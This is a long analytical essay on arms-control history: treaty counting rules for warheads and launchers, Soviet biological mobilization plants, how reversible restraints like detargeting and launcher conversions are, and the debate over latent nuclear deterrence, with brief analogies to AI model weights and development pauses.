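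The broader clause about a "base" was much less useful. During the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that Soviet radars and interceptor work, taken together, might be preparation for a nationwide defence, but it never got the Soviet government to agree that this was a violation. The two governments eventually agreed about Krasnoyarsk because the location rule needed no interpretation. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

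### One missile under three counting rules

A long-range missile can carry several warheads. Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine but not how many warheads a missile holds. Cold War treaty negotiators therefore counted how many warheads a missile could carry.

Under the Second Agreed Statement of the 1979 SALT II treaty, if a type of missile had been tested with two or more independently aimed re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even those that carried only one. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* notes that a "warhead" in this treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object.

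The counting rules are in Article III of START I, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. A new type of missile counted for as many warheads as the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any of its test flights. The negotiators also set a minimum, to stop a government from testing a missile with one warhead and later loading it with eight. This was 40 per cent of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle in its tests and rounded down. A missile that could throw 1,100 kg and had flown with 100 kg re-entry vehicles would count for at least four warheads.

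The same approach applied to launchers, so an empty silo counted as if it held a missile. A new silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

A government could, within limits, lower the number of warheads counted for some existing missile types. If it lowered the count by more than two, or by any amount for the American Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. This made the reduction hard to reverse, because the government would have to build more platforms to restore the old load.

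According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia wanted similar rules in the Moscow Treaty of 2002. Russian negotiators reportedly proposed counting each missile at the maximum number of warheads it could carry, so that missiles would have no spare room for stored warheads. The Bush administration refused because it wanted to be able to put warheads back on missiles at short notice. It also objected to paying to destroy missiles and launchers it might need.

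The treaty that emerged set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads" for the end of 2012 but did not define the term. The United States counted only warheads that were "operationally deployed". That phrase comes from a 2001 announcement by President Bush and does not appear in the treaty's articles. The two governments could not agree on a title either. The Russian title refers to reducing strategic offensive "potentials", but the American count excluded most of that potential.

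New START, signed in 2010, returned to detailed definitions but kept the idea of counting real loads. Its Article III counts "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on deployed missiles. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many it carried. This made actual loads easier to verify, so negotiators no longer had to count what a missile might hold. The treaty also dropped START I's assumption about launchers. An empty launcher counted as non-deployed, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, but still fell under a separate cap of 800 launchers and bombers.

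The American Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that START I counted as carrying eight warheads, shows the difference. Suppose the navy loads one with four warheads and stores the other four without formally changing the missile's START I count.

| Condition of the missile | START I | Moscow Treaty, as the US counted | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight warheads on board | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Four on board, four in storage | 8 | 4 | 4 |
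| Missile removed while its submarine is in overhaul | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The four stored warheads put back on board | 8 | 8 | 8 |

START I counted all four warhead places on the missile, so moving warheads into storage did not change the count. The later treaties counted stored warheads only once they were back on the missile.

Across the whole force, the United States had 5,916 strategic warheads in 2009 under START I's rules, but 2,126 by its own count for the Moscow Treaty. START I also counted 96 ballistic missiles that were no longer there, because the navy had left the old launch tubes in place when it converted four submarines to carry cruise missiles. The published totals are consistent with each of those missiles counting as six warheads, or 576 in all.

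Bombers, by contrast, counted for far less than they could carry. Under START I, a B-2 that could carry 16 nuclear bombs counted as one warhead, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that full bomber loads would have raised the American total above 7,000. New START applied the one-warhead rule to every heavy bomber. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule because it freed a large number of places under the limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* mentions a practical argument for the rule, which is that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of actual loads would have been close to zero.

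Stored warheads became more important as soon as New START expired on 5 February 2026. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race*, the United States could add 480 weapons at bomber bases within weeks, almost 1,000 warheads on submarines within months, and 400 on land-based missiles within years. With the 1,550 allowed under the old limit, the total would be about 3,400, close to the 3,500 in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Life after New START* (2026).

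The land-based missiles are slow to reload partly because of their hardware. Some Minuteman IIIs would need new equipment before they could carry several warheads again, according to TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean for America's stockpile*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) estimates that reloading would take three to four years for Minuteman and months for Trident. One stored warhead can therefore take years longer to restore than another, but New START counted both as zero.

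Supporters of the reserve think it should work this way. The National Institute for Public Policy regards reloading as a timely way to respond to China's build-up. A government that can reverse its cuts may also agree to deeper ones. The day after the treaty ended, DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" for the president to use. By 10 February the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington were holding no talks on a replacement treaty.

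### Biological weapons and the Soviet standby plants

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. The Soviet Union took it as a promise not to use them first and kept an offensive programme, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* recounts. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), by contrast, promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

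This wording does not limit production capacity. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the convention does not define the prohibited items, so whether something is banned depends on its type, quantity and purpose. A limit on equipment would have been awkward to write, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and every country with a pharmaceutical industry has some. The main Western governments had also come to doubt that biological weapons were of much military use, and accepted a treaty without inspections.

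The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was building a new network of biological weapons sites at about the same time. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, these institutes looked civilian and ran parallel to the military system. Many belonged to Biopreparat. A presentation from the University of Maryland (2019) lists about 40 Biopreparat facilities besides its main institutes, including "mobilization plants" at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza. Such plants could do civilian work or stand partly idle in peacetime. When war approached, they needed only seed cultures, trained staff and orders to switch to weapons production.

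The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* describes four biological weapons sites in Kazakhstan, including another large plant at Stepnogorsk. Kanatjan Alibekov, who had run the plant and later moved to the United States, said that in wartime it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

The Soviet programme as a whole plainly broke the convention, since its scientists developed and produced agents for use as weapons, but the legal position of an idle plant is less clear. The convention bans equipment for delivering germs, but not equipment for growing them. Its quantity test would have caught very little before mobilisation began, because a seed culture small enough to pass as vaccine research can become tonnes of agent within weeks. A prosecutor would have had to prove the plant's purpose, and the Foster criteria leave the same difficulty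 in the NPT.

Inspectors could not have looked for that proof because the convention gave nobody the right to enter. Most of what outsiders know came from defectors, beginning in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. For almost twenty years, the counting rule had covered hard-to-find weapons but not the factories that could have supplied them.

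### When negotiators have counted capacity

Negotiators have been most willing to count capacity that takes a long time to build, is visible to outsiders and has little civilian use. Missile silos meet all three conditions, and START I counted even empty ones. Anti-missile radars fit nearly as well. Population and heavy industry are visible and slow to build, but no state will limit them for the sake of an arms treaty. Fermenters have civilian uses and fit inside ordinary buildings. A saved AI model is more like a fermenter than a silo, since it has obvious commercial uses and satellites cannot see it.

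Several cases fit less well. The ABM Treaty restricted early-warning radars even though they had a legitimate purpose that both superpowers valued. It could do so because a warning radar and a radar for nationwide defence would stand in different places. A legitimate use is less of an obstacle if the permitted and forbidden versions can be told apart from outside.

Enrichment plants have a large civilian use and look much the same whatever their purpose, yet the 2015 agreement counted Iran's centrifuges one by one. Versailles restricted German factories in a similar way. In both cases the limits applied to a single country under heavy pressure, and Iran received sanctions relief in return. NPT members have never accepted such limits for everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, however, requires all its members to destroy factories that have made chemical weapons or convert them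 to permitted uses.

The Soviet Union's standby plants were slow to build, and their surplus capacity had little real civilian purpose. They went uncounted because outsiders could not tell them apart from pharmaceutical works. If outsiders cannot identify capacity, how long it took to build matters little for the counting rule.

The change from START I to the Moscow Treaty is the hardest case to fit to the pattern. Missiles and launchers were as slow to build, as visible and as military in 2002 as in 1991, and the two governments already had a working method for counting their capacity. The governments dropped that method because the United States wanted to keep its reserve and Russia was too weak to insist on counting it.

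## When a restraint is reversible

A government can eventually undo almost any restraint. It can put a stored warhead back on its missile or rebuild a factory it destroyed. Its rivals therefore want to know how long a reversal would take, what it would cost, what skills it would require and whether they would notice it in time.

### Stopping, disabling, converting and destroying

*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) treats irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty. According to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), an international group of verification specialists added time and the likelihood of detection in 2018. Governments still have no agreed definition of irreversibility. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (New Paradigms Forum), Ford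 objects that it is confusing to demand something nobody can achieve. The scale largely avoids this objection because it requires only that rearming be slow, expensive and easy to detect.

Suppose a state wants to restrain an enrichment plant. If it stops the plant, the operators switch off the machines and leave everything in place. If it disables the plant, the operators remove or damage parts, and they have to replace or repair them before a restart. North Korea disabled parts of its Yongbyon site, and the steps would have delayed a restart by only about a year. If the state converts the plant from making bomb material to making reactor fuel, the machines keep running and the staff stay in practice. If it destroys the plant, it has to build a new one to enrich uranium there again.

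These measures usually become harder to undo in that order, but disabling something in the right way can be nearly as permanent as destroying it. The nuclear policy specialist Matthew Bunn has proposed such a method for warheads. A modern warhead contains a "pit", a hollow sphere of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, with a thin tube that lets gas in. Technicians would push steel wire through the tube until a tangle of it filled the sphere, which would prevent the surrounding explosives from compressing the pit enough for a chain reaction. To restore the warhead, its owner would have to take it apart, cut the pit open and remanufacture it. Bunn thinks a country could treat thousands of warheads in a few weeks, and inspectors could confirm the wire was there with a gamma-ray image of a small patch of the pit, which would reveal little about the design.

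How much a measure achieves also depends on what the state keeps. Demolishing a pit factory, for example, makes little difference if the state has a store of pits. Cliff and colleagues therefore describe five levels of disarmament, each including the measures of the levels before it.

| Level | What the state gives up | What it could still use to rearm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembled warheads and the production of material for weapons | Pits, stocks of material, idle plants |
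| 2 | Pits | Other stocks of material, idle plants |
| 3 | All highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, with inspection of all nuclear sites | Civil enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| 4 | All enrichment and reprocessing plants | Reactors, their fuel and trained staff |
| 5 | All nuclear facilities, including reactors | Knowledge and trained people |

The United States and Russia have never agreed to reach even the first level. None of their treaties has required either country to dismantle any warheads.

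### Missiles without targets, 1994

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their strategic missiles would have no targets from 30 May. They promised that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, US Government Publishing Office, 1994).

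The change affected only the data in the missiles' computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types held no targeting information after it. The computer in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for alignment, so the air force set it to a point in the open ocean. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* pointed out before the deadline that crews could restore the old targets in seconds to minutes and remained on duty around the clock.

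Neither government let outsiders confirm the new settings, according to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*. Access would not have helped much, because the crew could have changed the settings again as soon as an inspector left. The inspector would also have needed to read the missile's guidance computer, which both militaries kept secret.

Supporters said that a missile launched by accident would now be less likely to hit a city. This benefit does not depend on trusting the other side's intentions, because neither government wants an accidental war. But Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, argued that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would revert to its wartime target. If he was right, Americans gained little protection from accidental Russian launches.

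In 1997, Yeltsin said that Russia would take the warheads off missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides corrected this to another promise about targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997). Removing the warheads would have been a stronger restraint, though still a weak one. Cliff and colleagues estimate that a country could put stored warheads back on their usual missiles within hours or days. The estimates of months and years for reloading American forces are for adding extra warheads across the whole fleet.

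### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. They signed no treaty to cover the pause and allowed no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to announce any test beforehand.

The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in the next nine weeks, including a 50-megaton explosion on 30 October that remains the largest ever. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the weapons, later wrote that he had objected when Nikita Khrushchev told the scientists in July to prepare. The Soviet Union therefore had at least seven weeks to prepare before its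 announcement, which gave other countries only a day or two of public warning.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, a small one, took place in Nevada ten days later. The United States had no large series ready. It did not resume testing in the atmosphere, where both countries tested their biggest weapons, until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Both countries had accepted the same restraint, but the Soviet Union could undo it much faster because it had prepared to.

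In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy explained the American delay by saying that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word. He also ruled out another moratorium without inspection. His explanation suited his case for new tests, but paused programmes do lose people and skills unless someone pays to keep them ready.

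The United States then paid to stay ready to resume nuclear testing. When it joined a 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests, President Kennedy promised the Senate that the country would stay able to resume atmospheric testing quickly. The government maintained a base for this purpose on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific into the 1970s. The last American nuclear test was in September 1992, and the next year President Clinton told the weapons laboratories to remain able to test again within two to three years.

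Later official plans gave different preparation times for different kinds of test. A simple explosion, with few instruments and some rules waived, would take six to ten months to prepare. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and a test of a new kind of weapon might take five. The shortest figure matters most if the aim is to send a political signal, but it is a poor guide to how soon the weapons laboratories could learn something useful from testing.

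This standby capacity became an issue again in October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests, and his defence minister said the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice. In February 2026 the US government accused both Russia and China of having tested, and the State Department suggested that the United States might resume testing too, as Semafor reported. Because both sides keep test sites on standby, each can interpret routine maintenance at the other's sites as preparation for a test.

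### Launchers that Russia said the Americans could convert back

According to the Arms Control Association, New START capped launchers and bombers at 800 to stop either side from keeping a large reserve for a breakout. A country could take a launcher or bomber off the count by making it incapable of nuclear use.

The United States converted 56 launch tubes this way, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines, along with 41 B-52H bombers. When the treaty's limits took effect in February 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions. It also objected that the Americans had left four silos off the count by calling them "training silos".

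The dispute mattered because the Americans were already at the treaty's limit. US State Department figures for 2019 add up to exactly 800 launchers and bombers, and counting the disputed tubes and bombers would have raised the total to 897. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, and the navy had 239 undeployed Tridents.

Pavel Podvig's *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018) explains that the US Navy disabled the tubes by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the covers shut. Podvig understood that the United States did not deny it could reverse this. It replied that the treaty did not explicitly require irreversible conversion, and that Russian inspectors could check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* agrees that the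 treaty had no such requirement, and notes that Russia took its complaint to the US Congress in an unprecedented letter.

The treaty required each country to carry out conversions in a way that let the other party "confirm the results". If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting country had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not say what would happen if the demonstration failed to convince the other party. Podvig first thought that Russia had the better argument and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He then found that the treaty's protocol let each country choose from several procedures, including removing the gas generators. He conceded that Russia's case was weaker than he had believed, though he still thought it had a point.

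The treaty may have been this loose partly because of Russia itself. Podvig recalls that the Russians had complained about the cost of destroying and converting weapons under START I, so the negotiators of New START preferred simple, cheap procedures. These saved both countries money but led to disputes about whether the conversions were good enough.

The American reply also depended on Russia continuing to inspect. According to the US State Department (2023), Russia gave no notice of any inspection in the United States after 25 February 2020, and it refused American inspections from August 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications (US State Department, *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report*, 2025). Russia had given up the access that the United States offered in answer to its complaint.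 The tubes remained bolted shut, but Russian inspectors could not verify this, which shows how easily a converted launcher can go unchecked.

When New START expired in February 2026, Russia offered to keep to its limits if the United States did the same, and Trump refused (El Español, *Los planes de rearme nuclear de EEUU tras el fin del tratado*, 2026). Trump had earlier told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Lewis and Stein mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026).

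The American air force said it was ready to make every B-52 nuclear-capable again. According to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, 30 of its 76 B-52Hs carried only conventional weapons, and converting them back would mean replacing wiring, connection boxes and the switches for nuclear codes. Congress had authorised the conversion but had not ordered it or set a budget or timetable, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*. The navy could reopen four missile tubes on each submarine, and the extra missiles it began loading that month presumably went into some of them. All 56 tubes together would hold 448 warheads if each missile carried eight.

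Russia was therefore right that the conversions were reversible, although this did not make them a violation. Podvig doubted that the tubes changed the military balance much, since the United States could add many warheads to its other missiles. The tubes did make the treaty harder to extend. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not mention Russia's own suspension of the treaty three years earlier.

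### Destroying chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further than any of these arrangements. A member must declare every plant that it designed, built or used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1946, even one that has stood idle for decades. It must stop work there at once and close the plant within 90 days. The original members had to destroy these plants within ten years of the convention coming into force.

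A member could ask to convert a plant to peaceful use if it had a compelling need, but the other members had to approve. The convention requires a converted plant to be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary factory that makes medicines, pesticides or similar products. Specialised weapons equipment must be removed, but tanks and pipes with normal industrial uses may stay. Inspectors keep their access for at least ten years after the conversion.

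This standard is realistic. Every country with a chemical industry has some capacity to make chemical weapons, and the convention removes only the head start that a former weapons plant would have over other factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, has verified that members destroyed 74 of the 97 plants they declared and converted the other 23.

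The process works only for declared plants. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors watched it destroy its declared equipment, yet OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Syria had either hidden some of its capacity or rebuilt it. Destroying the declared plants gave other countries little reassurance while they doubted that Syria had declared everything.

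### Knowledge and trained people

A treaty cannot remove a state's knowledge of how to build a weapon. Mayhew and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to eliminate the knowledge behind a nuclear programme, because the science is old and a determined state could revive it. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted a model's weights would still employ the people who trained it.

In a 1995 paper drawing on interviews with weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is less durable than it looks. Much of it is "tacit", meaning that people have not written it down and perhaps cannot. A machinist learns to shape a bomb component by working beside someone who already can, and a designer learns from past tests which simplifications are safe. If a generation of such people retired without training successors,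 the next would have to reinvent part of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that in this sense the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

They also pointed to early copies of the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a near copy until 1949. British scientists had worked on the original at Los Alamos, yet Britain still needed more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so in 1947. Neither delay isolates the effect of lost skill, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

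A material code-named Fogbank gives cleaner evidence. The United States made it for a submarine warhead until the late 1980s, then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had worked partly because of an impurity whose importance the first producers didn't know and so couldn't have recorded.

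Critics dispute how much missing craft knowledge holds a state back. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, although nobody built it. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that small teams have repeatedly developed basic centrifuges without much foreign help, so missing craft knowledge does not reliably stop a state. Computer-controlled machine tools and better simulations have also replaced some, but not all, of the old skills.

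Different goals may explain much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. Fogbank had to match an existing part in a sophisticated warhead, while the young physicists only had to design something that would probably explode. Losing tacit knowledge can therefore delay the restoration of an advanced arsenal by years but delay a crude bomb much less.

Workers' knowledge is also lost slowly. Cliff and colleagues cite George Perkovich and James Acton's view that a former nuclear power would keep an advantage for as long as its last weapons workers were alive. Governments could watch what these workers publish or where they work, but closer monitoring would soon conflict with the workers' rights. An AI pause of a few months hardly affects what a workforce knows, unless the workers leave.

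### What made a restraint credible to the other side

A restraint was most convincing when the evidence for it lasted after the inspectors had gone. A demolished plant stays demolished even if a later government expels the inspectors, and satellites may detect a replacement. The submarine tubes needed repeated visits because a crew could replace the generator and unbolt the cover. Cliff and colleagues warn against confusing verification with irreversibility, since inspectors can detect a reversal but cannot prevent it.

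How quickly a measure can be reversed matters only relative to how quickly the other side can respond. In 1961, seven weeks of secret preparation gave the Soviet Union an advantage because the United States needed almost eight months to match its atmospheric tests. If both countries had needed eight months, or if inspectors had been watching the test sites, the Soviet Union would have gained much less by resuming first. A government can therefore reduce its risk from a rival's reversible restraint by shortening its own response time, but the rival may see that as preparation to cheat.

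Negotiators also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a completed restraint and who decides. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a standard for conversion and gave the other members a vote. New START gave Russia the right to examine a conversion but no clear right to reject it, and a dispute over conversions was still unresolved when the treaty ended.

Governments often refuse permanent measures because of the burdens they impose. Mayhew and colleagues find that the measures that give the most confidence also require the most intrusive inspections and cost the most. Many states accepted such measures for chemical weapons, which most armies had come to regard as of limited use. The nuclear powers have kept the ability to reverse almost every limit they have accepted, so their rivals have had to judge whether they would detect a reversal in time.

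## Whether latent capacity steadies rivals or provokes them

Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that nuclear disarmament could be safe if every former nuclear power were able to rebuild its weapons, because none would then gain by rebuilding first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought the same ability would turn every crisis into a race to rearm. Both men were writing about a hypothetical disarmed world, but some real states have latent nuclear capacity, and political scientists have studied whether it protects them or makes them targets.

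### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Schell argued that after nuclear disarmament, each country's ability to rebuild its weapons would deter the others from rearming. In a phrase quoted by Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Schell accepted that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Opponents of disarmament saw this as a decisive objection, because a cheat could rearm and threaten every country that had kept its word. Schell replied that the threatened countries would have the same knowledge and would rebuild too. The cheat would soon face much the same balance of terror as before, so a ruler who foresaw this would have no reason to rearm.

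This threat works only if the other countries can rebuild. Schell therefore wanted the treaty to permit and regulate preparations for making weapons, so that each country stayed at an agreed level of readiness. These preparations had to be able to survive an attack by whichever country rearmed first. He also wanted missile defences, because a cheat would have a small, untested force built in secret, while other countries could test and deploy their defences openly. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* said that this part of the book could have come from the Pentagon.

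Schell hoped to gain time. If no country had a working weapon, an accident or a misread warning could not start a nuclear war within minutes. In a letter in The New York Review of Books in October 1984, a reader wrote that Schell had in mind a rearmament time of about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, answered that no country could rearm so quickly after getting rid of everything it had. Even if Zuckerman was right, Schell's argument would hold as long as rearming took every country equally long.

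Michael Mazarr developed a faster version, "virtual nuclear arsenals", in a book he edited in 1997. Governments would take their weapons apart, for example by removing warheads from missiles, but keep the parts. Each could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. No weapon would normally be ready for use, so nuclear weapons would matter less in ordinary politics. An attacker would still have to expect nuclear retaliation, but it would come later. Under Mazarr's scheme, states would keep their warheads, so it is closer to storing a disassembled bomb than to abolition.

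Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, notes that such schemes appeal to the self-help arguments that realists normally use against disarmament. A government could protect itself by rebuilding, so it would not have to trust its rivals or a world authority. Some supporters of disarmament disliked the idea for the same reason. McFarlane (1984), reviewing Schell's *The Abolition*, complained that his plan continued the policy of deterrence. The German political scientist Harald Müller feared that virtual arsenals would also preserve the institutions that maintain them, whose staff would have an interest in preventing real abolition.

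### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked what would happen if a disarmed world went to war. He compared a latent nuclear power to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one the day after deciding to. He therefore wanted to know how many weapons a country could produce, and by when, because asking only whether it "has the bomb" was too crude. The United States took about five years to make its first two, while India, which has made weapons before, might need a few weeks or less.

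No treaty could remove this capacity, and Schelling thought a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator or at the bottom of a well. A responsible government would keep some for an emergency and assume that others had too. If a major war seemed likely, each government would expect its rivals to start rebuilding, so it would have to start at once.

The first country to rebuild its nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to use its monopoly, which might not last long. It could bomb its rivals' laboratories and stocks, or threaten to do so unless they let its teams in to dismantle everything. Every government would see its own actions as self-defence. Schelling expected at least ten countries to have rehearsed plans for rebuilding and lists of foreign facilities to attack, and he wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

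Decades earlier, the American strategist Herman Kahn thought that a country able to rearm quickly could keep rivals from gaining by cheating on arms control. But he also warned that if an agreement broke down, a country with a clear lead might attack to stop the arms race before its rival caught up. The usual historical comparison is with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning victories before Russia finished mobilising its larger army.

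The political theorist Kenneth Waltz doubted that factories could deter anyone, since only the weapons they make can. An aggressor might seize a city before its victim could rebuild its weapons, then bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war to get the city back. Ford also raises what I think is the most serious difficulty for Schell's argument.

A country with weak conventional forces might want everyone to have nuclear weapons again, because its own would protect it from a stronger neighbour. Schell's assumption that a country that cheats would be no better off once mutual deterrence returned is therefore false for such a country.

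### Dispersal, equal readiness and inspection

The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, who support latent deterrence, answer that modern tunnelling would let a country bury and disperse its facilities so well that a surprise attack would probably fail. Ford replies that the country would have to protect a whole system, including material stores, assembly plants, missiles and communications, and that an attacker might need to destroy only one essential part.

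Schelling had the same worry about proposals to store warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could then disable a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead or the transport between them, whereas it would have to find a patrolling submarine to disable an armed missile on board. Dispersal therefore helps only if the country duplicates every step of rebuilding, which is expensive.

If rivals were equally ready to rebuild, starting early would gain them little, because nobody could win the race by much. Mazarr also thought it highly unlikely that governments would plan to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Ford doubts that a peacetime doctrine would restrain a government about to lose its lead. Waltz argued that governments would worry constantly about falling behind and would compete to rebuild faster.

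Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, expected a race to rearm to become calmer once each side had some weapons ready. Ford answers that if ready weapons calm a crisis, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them. Schelling tentatively suggested a "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would quickly rebuild small arsenals together while the inspectors who had verified disarmament watched. This would limit the advantage of going first, but governments would have to negotiate it on the brink of war.

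Inspection could shorten a cheat's lead by giving others early warning. But David Kay, a former weapons inspector, warned that governments may not want to find violations. For example, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. In a disarmed world, a confirmed violation might force governments to restart the nuclear arms race, so they would be even more tempted to accept an innocent explanation. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell concedes that if Russia broke the agreement, other countries could stop it only by rearming. He wanted countries to continue past abolition with further steps "below zero".

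*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) traces Schelling's pessimism to a belief that nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a major crisis. Schelling's own essay gives some evidence against that belief by listing wars that nuclear-armed states fought without using nuclear weapons, including the American failure in Vietnam and the Soviet failure in Afghanistan. But neither superpower was fighting for its own survival or feared that its opponent there was about to build a bomb, so those two wars offer limited reassurance about a war between two former nuclear powers.

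### How states have used latent capacity

Nobody can test these arguments directly, but latent nuclear states, which could build nuclear weapons but have none, have existed alongside nuclear-armed ones since 1945. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024), describes three ways these states try to deter others.

States with latent nuclear capacity may threaten to acquire the bomb, which would be punishment enough for rivals who badly want to prevent it. In 1961 President Nasser said Egypt would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them. These states may also threaten to build a bomb during a war and use it later in the same war. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked and that a world war would follow. They may also let rivals suspect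 that they already have a bomb.

Such suspicion may achieve little, as Iraq's case shows. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear weapon by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, feared that Iraq might already have one. The coalition still began bombing in January and had driven Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February. The crash programme was also a real example of the wartime race that Schelling described, which Iraq lost.

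Fuhrmann explains why the delay in building a bomb weakens deterrence. The attacker has to anticipate a bomb that does not yet exist, and it may hope to win before the bomb is ready or to destroy the plants needed to make it. Even if it expects retaliation, a punishment a year away deters less than an immediate one. The threatened state also has to promise not to build the bomb if left alone, because otherwise its rivals have no reason to hold back.

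Latent capacity can also influence allies. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the American commitment to defend Japan. Ford thinks American officials are especially eager to give such assurances because they worry about a Japanese bomb.

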